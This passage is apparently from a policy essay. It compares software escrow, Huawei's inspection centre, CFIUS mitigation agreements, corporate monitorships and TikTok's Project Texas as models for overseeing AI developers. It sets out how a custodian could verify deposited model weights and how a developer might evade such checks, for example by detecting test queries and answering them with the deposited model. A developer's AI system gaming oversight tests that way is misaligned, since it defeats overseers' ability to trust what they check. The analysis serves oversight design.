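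A company that sells verification benefits from alarming figures, and the deposits that customers send for analysis may not be typical. An "incomplete" deposit could lack anything from a manual to half of its source code. Iron Mountain verified only about half of its deposits, so it could not have known the condition of the rest.

The nearest independent measure comes from *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015), a University of Arizona study that tested whether researchers could obtain and build the software behind published computer science papers. Of the 601 papers it examined, 402 had results that depended on code. The researchers searched the web for the code and emailed the papers' authors when they couldn't find it. They did not check whether the published results were correct.

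They obtained and built the code within 30 minutes for 32.3 per cent of the 402 papers. The figure rose to 48.3 per cent with no time limit, and to 54.0 per cent when they also counted papers whose authors believed the code would build with reasonable effort. The failures include papers whose authors never supplied any code. One author had lost everything when several disks crashed, and another said that only a student who had since left knew how to operate the system.

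The researchers also asked authors whether the published code was the version that had produced the results. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, the later journal article, 83.1 per cent of the 177 who answered said it was. Another 12.4 per cent said it wasn't but they could supply the right version, and 4.5 per cent said they couldn't supply it. So about one in six had shared a different version from the one they had used. The true share may be higher, since authors with tidy records were probably more willing to answer.

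A failed build can also be the inspector's fault. The Arizona team's first study, *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues, 2013), allowed only 30 minutes per build. Volunteers re-examined some of its verdicts for Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* and managed to build the code in 34 of the roughly 110 cases it had counted as failures. Because they concentrated on the failures, their work doesn't show how often the first study wrongly counted a build as successful.

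Olszewski, Lu and colleagues found similar problems in a newer study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025). They collected 579 sets of code and other materials from security papers published between 2013 and 2023, spent up to an hour debugging each one, and got 35 per cent to run. Many projects didn't list the components they needed, or required versions that no longer existed.

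At two of the conferences, committees had examined the code for some of these projects and awarded them badges. Of the 22 projects with a badge for reproduced results, about a quarter did not run when Olszewski and colleagues tried them. A few projects with a badge for available code linked to an empty repository. The committees may have been right at the time, because authors can change or delete files later and outside components go out of date. An escrow agent's certificate can go out of date in the same way.

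Escrow deposits may well be in better condition than academic code, because a software vendor has a contract and a paying customer, while academics have little reason to maintain old code. But commercial programs tend to be larger and to contain more of other companies' software, which makes them harder to rebuild. I think the academic figures are a good reason to distrust an untested deposit, but I would not use them to estimate how many commercial deposits fail.

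### When the vendor objects

A complete deposit helps only if the customer can get it. Iron Mountain's lawyer, Frank McGinn, says customers sometimes wrongly expect the agent to judge whether a release condition has occurred.

Few disputes over release reach a judgment, and the law firm Fieldfisher's *Source code escrow* calls escrow cases "as instructive as they are rare". It describes a dispute between FilmFlex, which streamed films for companies such as Virgin Media, and Piksel, which had built the streaming platform and resisted handing over its source code. An expert told the High Court that FilmFlex could realistically use its licence only by modifying that code, and Piksel did not challenge this evidence. The court decided that FilmFlex was entitled to the code, including the copy held by the escrow agents, according to Counsel's *FilmFlex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd*.

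A dispute over the video game *Six Days in Fallujah* shows that parties can disagree about whether the condition for a handover has been met. It did not involve escrow, but the publisher had a similar right to take over development if the developer, Victura, repeatedly failed to deliver satisfactory versions. The publisher rejected version 0.6, partly because characters froze in mid-action. Victura argued that the publisher had decided beforehand to reject it in order to get Victura's source code, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court refuses to hand either side the 'keys to the kingdom'*. Lewis Silkin's *Game developer and publisher battle over step-in rights* (2026) reports that Victura had spent more than $50 million on the game. The court would not give either side control before the trial.

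The law firm Bristows' *A step in to the unknown* concludes that step-in rights may be very difficult to use even when the contract carefully defines the conditions. A contract that released a model's weights if the model proved "unsafe" would invite similar disputes, probably with more money at stake.

Many customers pay for escrow in case the licensor goes bankrupt, but bankruptcy creates legal problems of its own. In the United States, the trustee who manages a bankrupt company's affairs can reject contracts that both sides are still carrying out. In 1985, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence, leaving the licensee, Lubrizol, with only a claim for money. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009) explains that a licensee can now keep its rights, including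 those under an escrow agreement, if it continues to pay royalties.

Raymond quotes lawyers from the 1980s who also warned that a clause releasing the code because the vendor has filed for bankruptcy may be invalid, and that bankruptcy freezes attempts to take the vendor's property, which might include the deposit. They advised customers to tie release to something else, such as the vendor's failure to maintain the program. EscrowTech's guide also recommends that the agent own the physical copy and that the customer receive its licence at the start, before any bankruptcy.

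A custodian that held Larkfield's model weights on behalf of the public might not get the same protection, because Section 365(n) protects licensees and the custodian might not be one. If Larkfield went bankrupt, its creditors would probably regard the weights as its most valuable asset and object to anyone else using them.

### Inspectors whom Huawei employed

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British telecoms companies were using Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted to limit the risk of relying on a Chinese supplier for critical networks. The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code and hardware for weaknesses.

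The centre's formal arrangements made it look easy for Huawei to control. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei owned the centre, which agreed its annual budget with the company. Its managing director needed a letter of authority from Huawei to manage money and staff.

Several safeguards worked against this. Staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved their work programme. From 2014, an Oversight Board supervised the centre and reported to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry.

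The Board also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check every year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020, they found that Huawei had been late in renewing the letter of authority and that six of the nine hardware requests had arrived late. The Board decided that neither problem had harmed the centre's work. It was more worried about a contractual matter that had in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose to inspect. Ernst & Young's audit did not cover the quality of the centre's technical work.

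### Matching the source code to the network

Huawei gave the inspectors source code, but Britain's networks ran binaries. The inspectors therefore needed binary equivalence, which is proof that the program on a machine comes from the source code they examined. In principle, they could compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the program in the network, as Weigl and colleagues did with aTunes.

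Checking that the inspected source code produced the binary in use requires a repeatable build, a process that turns the same source code into the same binary each time. Without one, a binary built from the inspected code may differ from the one in use in thousands of places for harmless reasons, such as a recorded date or a different compiler setting. Inspectors have to be able to explain every difference, because any of them could be a deliberate change. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out tampering, since a compiler that secretly added instructions would add them to both binaries.

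The centre still could not do this routinely in 2018, eight years after it opened. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes that year's report, in which the NCSC said it intended every Huawei product in British networks to have a repeatable build. Without repeatable builds, an inspector could find the source code sound and still not know whether customers had the same program.

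In 2020, Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds. The source code for each was easy to link to the product in use, and Huawei could explain any differences. The Board considered this in line with expectations. Huawei also promised binary equivalence for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The public could not check whether it did this, because the next report remained unpublished for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

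### From full to limited assurance

In its *1st Annual Report*, on 2014–15, the Board concluded that the centre's work had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". It repeated this conclusion in its *2016 Annual Report* and its 2017 report.

The Board changed its verdict in the report on 2017–18, offering "only limited assurance". A year later, it found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the Board did not attribute these defects to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei had made no material progress on the faults found earlier, as Li and Soo reported in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws*.

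One defect was another company's old operating system, which Huawei used in many products. Its maker was due to end mainstream support in 2020, after which newly discovered weaknesses would be more dangerous. In 2018, the Board demanded a plan for replacing it. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the telecoms companies had dealt with 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to fix.

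In 2019, the inspectors also found critical weaknesses in fixed-line equipment, which they blamed on particularly poor code. According to Converge Digest, the Board's 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance", and the Board had no confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to improve its engineering. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reports that the level of assurance stayed the same, but the risks still appeared manageable.

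The following year's results were mixed. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, and rewrote some of the faulty fixed-line code. But the inspectors kept finding new problems, and the Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

### Whether the inspection worked

In 2018 the Board presented the bad news as a sign of success, writing that the concerns had been "exposed through the proper functioning" of the oversight arrangements. This view has a lot of merit. The centre's staff worked for Huawei, yet they found embarrassing faults that the government then published. All the Board's members, including Huawei's own executive, agreed to the 2021 report. In Gujarat, the companies being audited also paid their auditors, but those auditors reported what their clients wanted. Security clearances and an intelligence agency that chose which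 products to inspect probably account for much of the difference, though this can't be proved from a single case.

Critics can reply that inspection is supposed to make a product safer, and Huawei's engineering was still poor after ten years of it. Each repair removed one fault while the same habits produced others. The Board could advise the National Security Adviser, but neither the Board nor the centre could order Huawei to change how it wrote software.

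I think the three early assurances were the most serious failure. The Board told the government that the risks were sufficiently mitigated while the centre apparently had no routine way to confirm that it was inspecting the code in use. Much of the bad engineering that the Board later described must already have existed. The later inspections were better at finding faults, and it would be unfair to blame the inspectors for Huawei's failure to fix the causes.

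The decision to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G mobile networks doesn't settle the argument, because ministers were responding to doubts about whether inspectors could keep vouching for the equipment rather than to its known defects. In January 2020, although the defects were public, the government was still willing to accept Huawei's equipment under restrictions that included continued inspection. In May, the United States tightened its rules on foreign products made with American technology. The NCSC feared that this would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance about some Huawei products. In July, the government announced that Huawei's equipment would have to leave the 5G networks by 2027.

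### Does the deposited model match?

Weights are easier to check than software in one respect, because a computer can use a weights file without compiling it. A custodian can therefore compare the fingerprint of its copy with the fingerprint of the file on Larkfield's machines.

The two files may differ for legitimate reasons, however. Companies often store each weight less precisely in the version that serves customers, because this makes the model cheaper to run. If Larkfield went from two bytes per weight to one, its 2-terabyte checkpoint would become a 1-terabyte file with a different fingerprint. The custodian would then need the conversion program and its exact settings to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Larkfield would have to make the conversion repeatable from the start, which Huawei had not done with its builds.

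Even when the weights match, a product can behave differently from the deposited model because it may add hidden instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and a system that sends different questions to different models. If Larkfield deposited only the weights, investigators might see the model answer a question about poisons that the product would have refused. The deposit should include these parts, or at least a dated record of them.

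Rebuilding the weights from their "source" would be expensive for a custodian, because it would mean repeating the training run. If the deposited weights match those in use, the custodian therefore knows which model Larkfield uses but learns little about how Larkfield trained it.

### Keeping the deposit current and able to run

Suppose Larkfield changes its model 20 times a year and deposits each new version ten days late. The custodian would hold an outdated model for 200 days of the year. Larkfield could avoid the delay by programming its systems to accept new weights only after the custodian confirms the deposit. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, perhaps with a deposit due within 24 hours.

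This would cover only the versions that go through the normal release process. The contract would have to cover internal models explicitly, and a monitor would have to look for any that Larkfield left out.

The deposit also has to work without Larkfield's help. Besides the weights and the software that runs them, the custodian would need the tokenizer (which converts text into the numbers the model processes), the configuration files and the exact versions of all the libraries. Much of this software is written for particular chips. The Arizona and security studies suggest that a custodian that only stored these files would have a good chance of finding something missing when it needed them.

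Testing a deposit would not cost much. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten chips can hold 2 terabytes of weights, and 16 would leave room for the calculations. At $2 per chip per hour, a two-day test would cost about $1,500, so testing 20 versions a year would cost about $31,000. Keeping the 16 chips available all year would cost about $280,000. Sixteen chips would be enough for investigators, but far too few to keep a service running for millions of people.

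When the custodian compares the deposited model's answers with the live product's, small differences in rounding can change the wording. A better test would compare the probabilities that the two systems assign to possible next words, with a limit agreed in advance on how far these may differ. Larkfield would have to be unable to distinguish the custodian's questions to the live product from ordinary use. Otherwise it could answer them with the deposited model and use another for everyone else.

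The custodian would also need people who know how to run the model. When a software developer failed, a publishing company that was an Iron Mountain customer hired the developer's engineers to work on the released code. Investigators might not have time to recruit Larkfield's former staff after an accident. Some escrow agents simulate a release to check whether a deposit is usable, and a custodian could do this every year with engineers who had never worked at Larkfield.

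## Who acts when a company breaks its agreement?

Like the inspectors at Huawei, most monitors depend on somebody else to act on their findings. In the United States, CFIUS enforces mitigation agreements, and prosecutors and regulators enforce settlements with companies accused of wrongdoing. The results vary widely. One bank lost part of its business after a monitor's report, and an aircraft maker that broke a settlement was then allowed to choose its own consultant.

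### How CFIUS gets a promise

When a foreign investor and a US business notify CFIUS of a deal, the committee has 45 days to review it and can spend another 45 investigating. If it finds a risk to national security, it can propose terms to reduce it. The companies can accept the terms, negotiate them or abandon the deal. If the risk remains, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who can block it.

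Negotiations often run past these deadlines. According to CFIUS, companies withdrew 61 of the notices they filed in 2025, mostly to get more time to consider the committee's terms, and refiled 51 of them. Some negotiations last for years, as those over TikTok's draft agreement did.

The government has the most leverage before a deal closes. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) describes a company that notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States almost two years after completing its purchase. The company withdrew the notice to deal with questions about export controls, then took more than nine months to file again. By the time the foreign owner agreed to sell, it had had access for almost three years to the technology that worried the committee. An AI developer negotiating terms for a model that its staff already use would have just as little reason to hurry.

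A typical agreement makes named people responsible for compliance. A security officer handles the daily work, and a security director may sit on the company's board. The company nominates them, and the monitoring agencies interview and approve them. GAO found that 17 of the 19 agreements it read required staff who met set criteria. One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a US citizen with no second nationality and eligible for a Secret clearance.

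These people work for the company, but CFIUS expects them to act in the interest of national security and to meet officials without other company representatives present. Apollo's contacts with OpenAI's staff are much more restricted.

Sixteen of the 19 agreements also gave officials the right to enter and inspect. On a site visit, they examine records and computer systems and interview ordinary staff as well as managers. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. Third-party monitors and auditors check on the company for some of the time between visits. Cook and colleagues add that if the company declines to investigate a suspected breach, a monitor can do so.

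### Owners who give up their votes

The Defense Department goes further when a foreign-owned company wants to work on classified contracts, because it also changes who runs the company. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps seats on the board, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. The outside directors are US citizens with security clearances, and the department must approve them.

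Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to proxy holders who meet similar conditions. The owner still receives the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger or sale of the company, but cannot direct the business. In return, the company can compete for the most secret work without the extra approval that a special security agreement may require.

Both arrangements set up a security committee of cleared directors and managers, and the department reviews compliance every year. If the company breaks the terms, the department can invalidate its clearance without calculating a fine or persuading a court, which shuts the company out of new classified contracts. The threat works because the company wants those contracts, so it would have little effect on a company that doesn't want classified work.

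CFIUS sometimes uses proxy holders and voting trustees too, but an owner can defeat such arrangements. In one case, a company's majority shareholders organised the removal of all its independent directors, which left the security director's position vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. CFIUS settled the case for $8.5 million.

A seat on the board doesn't guarantee independence either. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine both systems. She wanted to know whether overseers get their posts through national security experience or professional connections, how much they earn, and whether some sit on too many boards. The letter offers no evidence of abuse.

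An AI developer could adopt a version of this arrangement. If Larkfield needed the consent of a government-approved director to resume training after its pause, its managers could break their promise only by persuading or deceiving that director.

### From two vague agreements to more than 200

CFIUS's early agreements were hard to enforce because their terms were loose. For its 2002 report, GAO examined the only two that the committee had concluded under its own legal authority. One required a foreign owner to make a "good faith effort" to sell a subsidiary and allowed an alternative if no American buyer made a "reasonable" offer, but it defined neither term. The owner sold part of the subsidiary in exchange for shares in the buyer and called that a good faith effort, although at least one other company had offered to buy all of it.

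Neither agreement named an agency to check compliance. FBI officials had visited one company once and had no plans to return, and Defense Department officials indicated that monitoring was not their job. One agreement set deadlines but no consequences for missing them, and the company missed one of the deadlines. The Treasury agreed to name the responsible agency in future agreements, but doubted that more precise wording would have made the country safer.

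Another reason for the weak terms, according to Justice Department officials, was that the law on foreign takeovers gave them less bargaining power than they had with telecoms companies that needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission. They had negotiated stricter terms with those companies.

By 2024, the agreements were much more detailed, and the committee assigned agencies to monitor each one. But the agreements also accumulated, because most have no end date. Their number rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 at the end of 2022, roughly quadrupling in the last ten of those years.

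GAO reported in April 2024 that staffing had not kept pace with the workload. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle about 15 agreements, but the average was about 27. Treasury officials thought they should generally visit a company at least once a year, but for many agreements they visited about once every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it had too few people. The Treasury was doubling its monitoring staff, but had estimated how many it needed without a proper assessment.

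Even when officials found a serious breach, they had no agreed way to decide what to do about it. The monitoring agencies can set up a plan on their own to fix the problem, but every member of the committee must agree to a fine. Officials told GAO that getting this agreement was difficult, took up staff time and delayed action. The committee had no written steps for settling disagreements and no time limits. It also had no documented process for ending agreements that were no longer needed, and a request to end one typically took many months.

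The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations and has carried out three. According to GAO, the agencies have agreed to consider every two years whether each agreement should end, and to meet twice a year about staffing. The Treasury has also written down what its extra staff are for. The other two were still open in April 2025, when the written process for enforcement decisions was a draft and the Treasury had not finished working out how many monitoring staff it needed.

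### What breaches have cost

CFIUS's mildest response to a breach is a letter that records the violation and may count against the company if it offends again. The committee can also negotiate a repair plan, impose a fine, make the company submit its future deals for up to five years, or go to court. In serious cases, it can reopen its approval of the original deal.

Letters usually go to first-time offenders whose breaches were accidental and did no harm. But some of CFIUS's examples sound fairly serious, including one company's failure to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property.

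The committee imposed only two fines between 1975 and 2022, then six in 18 months, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The official list now has nine.

| Year | Penalty | What the company or investor did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeatedly broke its agreement, for example by not setting up required security policies |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data |
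| 2023 | $100,000 | Missed the deadline for a foreign owner to sell its stake |
| 2023 | $200,000 | Missed a similar deadline in another case |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Lost its security director when shareholders removed the independent directors |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | Submitted forged documents and other false information about a proposed deal |
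| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly |
| 2024 | $18 million | Failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |

The fine for the missing website notice was almost as large as the 2018 fine for repeated security failures. The term was clear enough that an official could check it by loading the page, which helped. The $18 million settlement punished the breach and also addressed the risk itself, because the foreign buyer also agreed to sell its stake in the subsidiary.

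T-Mobile's fine makes up about two-thirds of the $91 million total. The company signed its agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint and breached it between August 2020 and June 2021. CFIUS concluded that the breaches had harmed national security. T-Mobile said that technical problems had affected a few information requests from law enforcement, as BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) reports. T-Mobile was the first company that CFIUS had publicly named in this way.

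T-Mobile's merger was worth about $26 billion when the companies announced it, and the rules generally allowed a fine as large as the value of the transaction. T-Mobile paid about 0.2 per cent of that maximum, roughly three years after the last breach. CFIUS has since raised its maximum penalties, but T-Mobile's case suggests that the legal limit wasn't keeping fines low.

### Fewer visits and no announced fines

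President Trump's memorandum *America First Investment Policy* (White House, February 2025) promises to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversaries, such as China. It generally calls for agreements made up of concrete actions that companies can finish within a set time, instead of permanent and expensive obligations.

The new policy is reasonable in one respect. Agencies can easily check whether a company has sold a subsidiary by June, whereas a permanent duty needs permanent monitoring, and they were already short of staff. But some risks last as long as the foreign owner does. A company may need to replace suspect software only once, but it has to keep unauthorised people out of a sensitive database every day. The policy would suit Larkfield's pause but not its duty to protect the model weights.

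The committee disclosed no fines for 2025, although its agencies had found breaches, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. The number of agreements and conditions fell only slightly, from 242 to 234, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. At 40 visits a year, officials would need almost six years to check on each agreement once, compared with about three at the 2024 rate.

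The new policy may not be the main cause. Gaps in government funding paused the deadlines for the committee's cases for more than 120 days in 2025, and may have reduced visits too. CFIUS had also begun to rely less on mitigation before Trump returned to office. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the share of deals CFIUS cleared with mitigation fell from about 15 per cent in 2023 to 8 per cent in 2024. Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* concludes that the policy has not yet meaningfully changed the committee's practice.

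Pillsbury also cautions that the committee may have imposed fines without disclosing them. Still, the contrast with 2024 is sharp. Daly, Brooks and Coyle (2025), in *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, counted five fines that year, one more than the official list shows. A company would probably consider this difference when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

### Boeing's broken settlement

In January 2021, Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement over a charge that it had deceived regulators about a flight-control system on its 737 Max. The system had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing paid a $243.6 million fine but did not have to accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors had concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers were not behind it, so they let Boeing report on its own compliance.

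In January 2024, two days before the charge was due to lapse, a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found lax controls in Boeing's factories, according to Claims Journal (2025). In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing disputed this. A monitor who had spent three years testing that programme might not have prevented the accident, but could have told prosecutors much earlier whether the programme worked.

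Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay another fine, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. One reason was that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor, The Texas Lawbook reports. He also objected to a clause on diversity in the monitor's selection.

After the rejection, Boeing ended up with an easier deal. In May 2025, after the change of administration, the Justice Department stopped asking for a guilty plea. The Spokesman-Review points out that a conviction could have threatened Boeing's contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, although those agencies could have waived any ban. Under the new agreement, Boeing must pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety measures, according to Fortune (2025). It also hires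 a compliance consultant of its own choice instead of a monitor.

The consultant reports directly to the government, so the job is closer to a monitor's than the title suggests. But the new deal gave Boeing more say over who would watch it than the previous deal, which Boeing had lost partly because it had too much say.

O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the case in November 2025. He noted that the government had wanted a monitor because Boeing had failed to reform on its own, but now trusted Boeing to fix the problem with "a consultant of its own choosing" (quoted in Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes*). However, he concluded that the court had no authority to overrule the prosecutors. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge from the victims' families. Two weeks later, the families asked the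 full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

It is hard to tell how much Boeing's importance influenced the outcome. The department argued that the agreement secured money and reforms at once and avoided the uncertainty of a trial. That is a legitimate reason to settle, but it doesn't explain why Boeing no longer needed a monitor.

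### Standard Chartered and the suspended business

New York's Department of Financial Services was stricter with Standard Chartered, the bank whose consultants had softened their reports. In 2012, the department accused the bank of hiding transactions with Iranian customers and threatened to revoke its licence to operate in New York. The bank paid the department $340 million and accepted a monitor who reported directly to the regulator.

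The monitor tested the system for flagging suspicious payments and found that it had missed many high-risk ones, a large number of them from the bank's Hong Kong subsidiary and its branches in the United Arab Emirates. In August 2014, the department fined the bank $300 million. It also made the bank stop processing dollar payments for some high-risk customers in Hong Kong, required the department's approval for new dollar-clearing accounts, and extended the monitor's term by two years.

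This was easier than enforcing Boeing's settlement or a CFIUS agreement because the monitor had a specific system to test, the department could act on the findings without other agencies' consent, and the bank needed its New York licence to handle dollar payments. The department could also restrict one part of the business, which hurts more than a modest fine but does far less damage than closing the branch. A regulator that can choose only between a small fine and closure will often choose the fine.

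In this case, a monitor's report led to a serious penalty before the monitorship ended, whereas CFIUS fined T-Mobile about three years after the company's last breach. The case doesn't prove that the bank behaved better afterwards.

### What the AI agreements leave out

The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made with evaluators in autumn 2026 are much clearer about what outsiders may see than about what happens if they find a breach.

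Some of the terms are precise enough to enforce. Apollo has four defined claims to examine, and METR has a particular training run. But an evaluator that must decide whether a company's safeguards are "adequate" has the same trouble as the officials who had to interpret a "good faith effort". Larkfield's promise is similarly vague because it doesn't define when the assessment has "finished". A better version would name the document that ends the assessment and the person who has to sign it.

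The evaluators also have no one outside the company who must act on their findings. People who read METR's conclusions about Anthropic have no obligation to do anything about them. Transluce can approach OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay a release and is therefore more useful than a public report alone. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so it resembles a CFIUS security director more than CFIUS itself.

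Neither company has published any penalties for breaking its commitments. If Anthropic ignored a finding, METR could criticise it publicly or end the arrangement, but would have few options in between. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. If Larkfield had put its four-week pause into that framework, the pause could cost it up to $134 million in idle chips, while skipping it would bring a fine of at most $1 million, so even certain detection would not make the promise worth keeping for financial reasons alone.

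Larger penalties would help only if officials were willing to impose them on a company that the government and millions of customers rely on. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 suggests that US officials will sometimes stop a leading developer's product, but that case did not involve a broken promise. If hospitals and government departments used Larkfield's existing model, switching it off would punish them too. A regulator could instead copy New York's approach to Standard Chartered and forbid Larkfield from training its next model or taking on new customers, but let the existing service keep running.

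## How has outside inspection of TikTok worked?

The plan for TikTok is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to have one private company inspect and hold another's software and data on a government's behalf. Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, began examining TikTok's code in 2022, but the government never signed the agreement that would have required Oracle to report to it.

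About 170 million Americans use TikTok each month to watch short videos, which a program called the recommendation engine picks for each viewer. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has large operations in China. US officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to obtain Americans' data or secretly influence which videos they saw. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business. ByteDance challenged the order, and in February 2021 a court put the case on hold while the two sides negotiated.

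### The draft of August 2022

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), the evidence from a later lawsuit, includes the last draft agreement that TikTok sent the government. Under it, TikTok would move its most sensitive work into a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). The subsidiary's three directors would be US citizens with no past or present ties to ByteDance, and the agencies monitoring the agreement could reject any of them. The directors would have to put national security ahead of the subsidiary's interests.

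Oracle would store US users' data and run the US service in its own cloud. ByteDance would continue to write most of the software, but each change to the app would go through Oracle:

1. ByteDance sends the new source code to a secure "transparency centre", with a list of every component.
2. Oracle's engineers examine it by hand and with automated tools, and decide for themselves when they have finished.
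3. Oracle or USDS compiles the code, and Oracle signs the list of components digitally.
4. The new version goes to users.

Because the inspectors' side builds the program itself, this procedure avoids the matching problem that British inspectors had with Huawei.

However, the phone app was the only software Oracle had to review before release. It could review changes to the server software, which included the recommendation engine, up to 30 days after they went live. A manipulated feed could therefore have reached users for a month before Oracle checked the code behind it.

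The draft protected Oracle's independence in several ways. TikTok's side would pay Oracle at normal industry rates but could not dismiss it without the monitoring agencies' consent. Oracle could not acquire shares in the companies it was checking. If it suspected malicious code, it had to tell the government before it told ByteDance.

Other outsiders would check both Oracle's work and TikTok's. They would include a second code inspector, a cybersecurity auditor, an auditor of overall compliance, and a third-party monitor who could attend the subsidiary's board meetings. The companies would put the second inspector's fee in escrow each year so they could not withhold it after an unwelcome report.

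Oracle could also suspend some or all of the service. It would do so after two to four days' notice if ByteDance refused to change its code and Oracle saw no other way to ensure compliance. A majority of the subsidiary's directors could overrule Oracle by giving the government detailed reasons. The government could order a temporary stop itself, but only for certain violations.

Under another clause, inspectors looking for manipulation could not make a formal finding against the recommendation engine solely because of what it showed people. The reason given in the draft was that machine learning can produce varied results even when it works as documented. That is true, but an inspector who saw a suspicious pattern in the videos would have had to find its cause in the software.

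### What TikTok built without a signature

TikTok called its plan Project Texas and began carrying it out while the talks continued. Perault and Sacks (2023), in *Project Texas*, reported that the company expected to spend $1.5 billion setting up the subsidiary and up to $1 billion a year running it. Perault (2024), in *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, described the plan's progress in May 2024. Both articles rely on briefings from TikTok, which has helped fund the research centre that Perault directed.

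| Part of the plan | Position in May 2024, according to TikTok |
|---|---|
| US subsidiary | Running, with more than 2,000 staff |
| Independent board | Missing; the government had not approved TikTok's nominees |
| Hosting by Oracle | Running for every US user |
| Code review by Oracle | Under way at centres in the United States, Britain and Australia |
| Oracle's security "wrapper" around the app | Unfinished |
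| Deletion of older US data from foreign servers | Unfinished, as was the outside audit of it |
| Third-party monitor and compliance auditor | Not appointed |
| Reports of risks to the government | Missing; the government had not agreed to receive them |
| Shutdown switch | Working, in Oracle's hands |

So Oracle could look for problems, but many of the arrangements for acting on them did not exist. It had no agreed way to report a risk to officials, and there were no independent directors to insist on a repair. It could stop the service, but without a signed agreement it presumably had no duty to do so. In this respect, Oracle was much like the evaluators AI companies now invite in.

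TikTok was only partly responsible for the delay. It could not get its directors approved, or appoint someone to monitor an agreement, while the government was unwilling to sign one.

### The government's reasons and TikTok's reply

The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) also published sworn statements from both sides, with some of the government's evidence blacked out. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained why the government had rejected the draft.

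Part of the problem was the amount of code. ByteDance had told officials in 2022 that TikTok's source code ran to 2 billion lines, about 40 times as many as Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing all of it would take three years, even if ByteDance stopped making its regular changes. The draft gave Oracle 180 days for its first inspection, about a sixth of that time.

Newman also argued that even a perfect review would miss some abuses. TikTok employees can "heat" a video, or manually boost it so that more people see it. The company uses this feature for ordinary commercial reasons, but someone could use it to spread propaganda. An inspector reading the code would learn that the feature exists, but not why an employee used it on a particular day. A boosted video may also look like one that became popular by itself.

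Both objections stemmed from distrust of ByteDance. Under the draft agreement, some US users' data would still go to China, and ByteDance's leaders would still have some control over the US business. Newman said Chinese law could compel ByteDance to help the authorities and forbid it to disclose that help. He also cited press reports and civil lawsuits as reasons not to trust the company. The agreement would have left many daily decisions to ByteDance, and the government lacked the resources to check them all.

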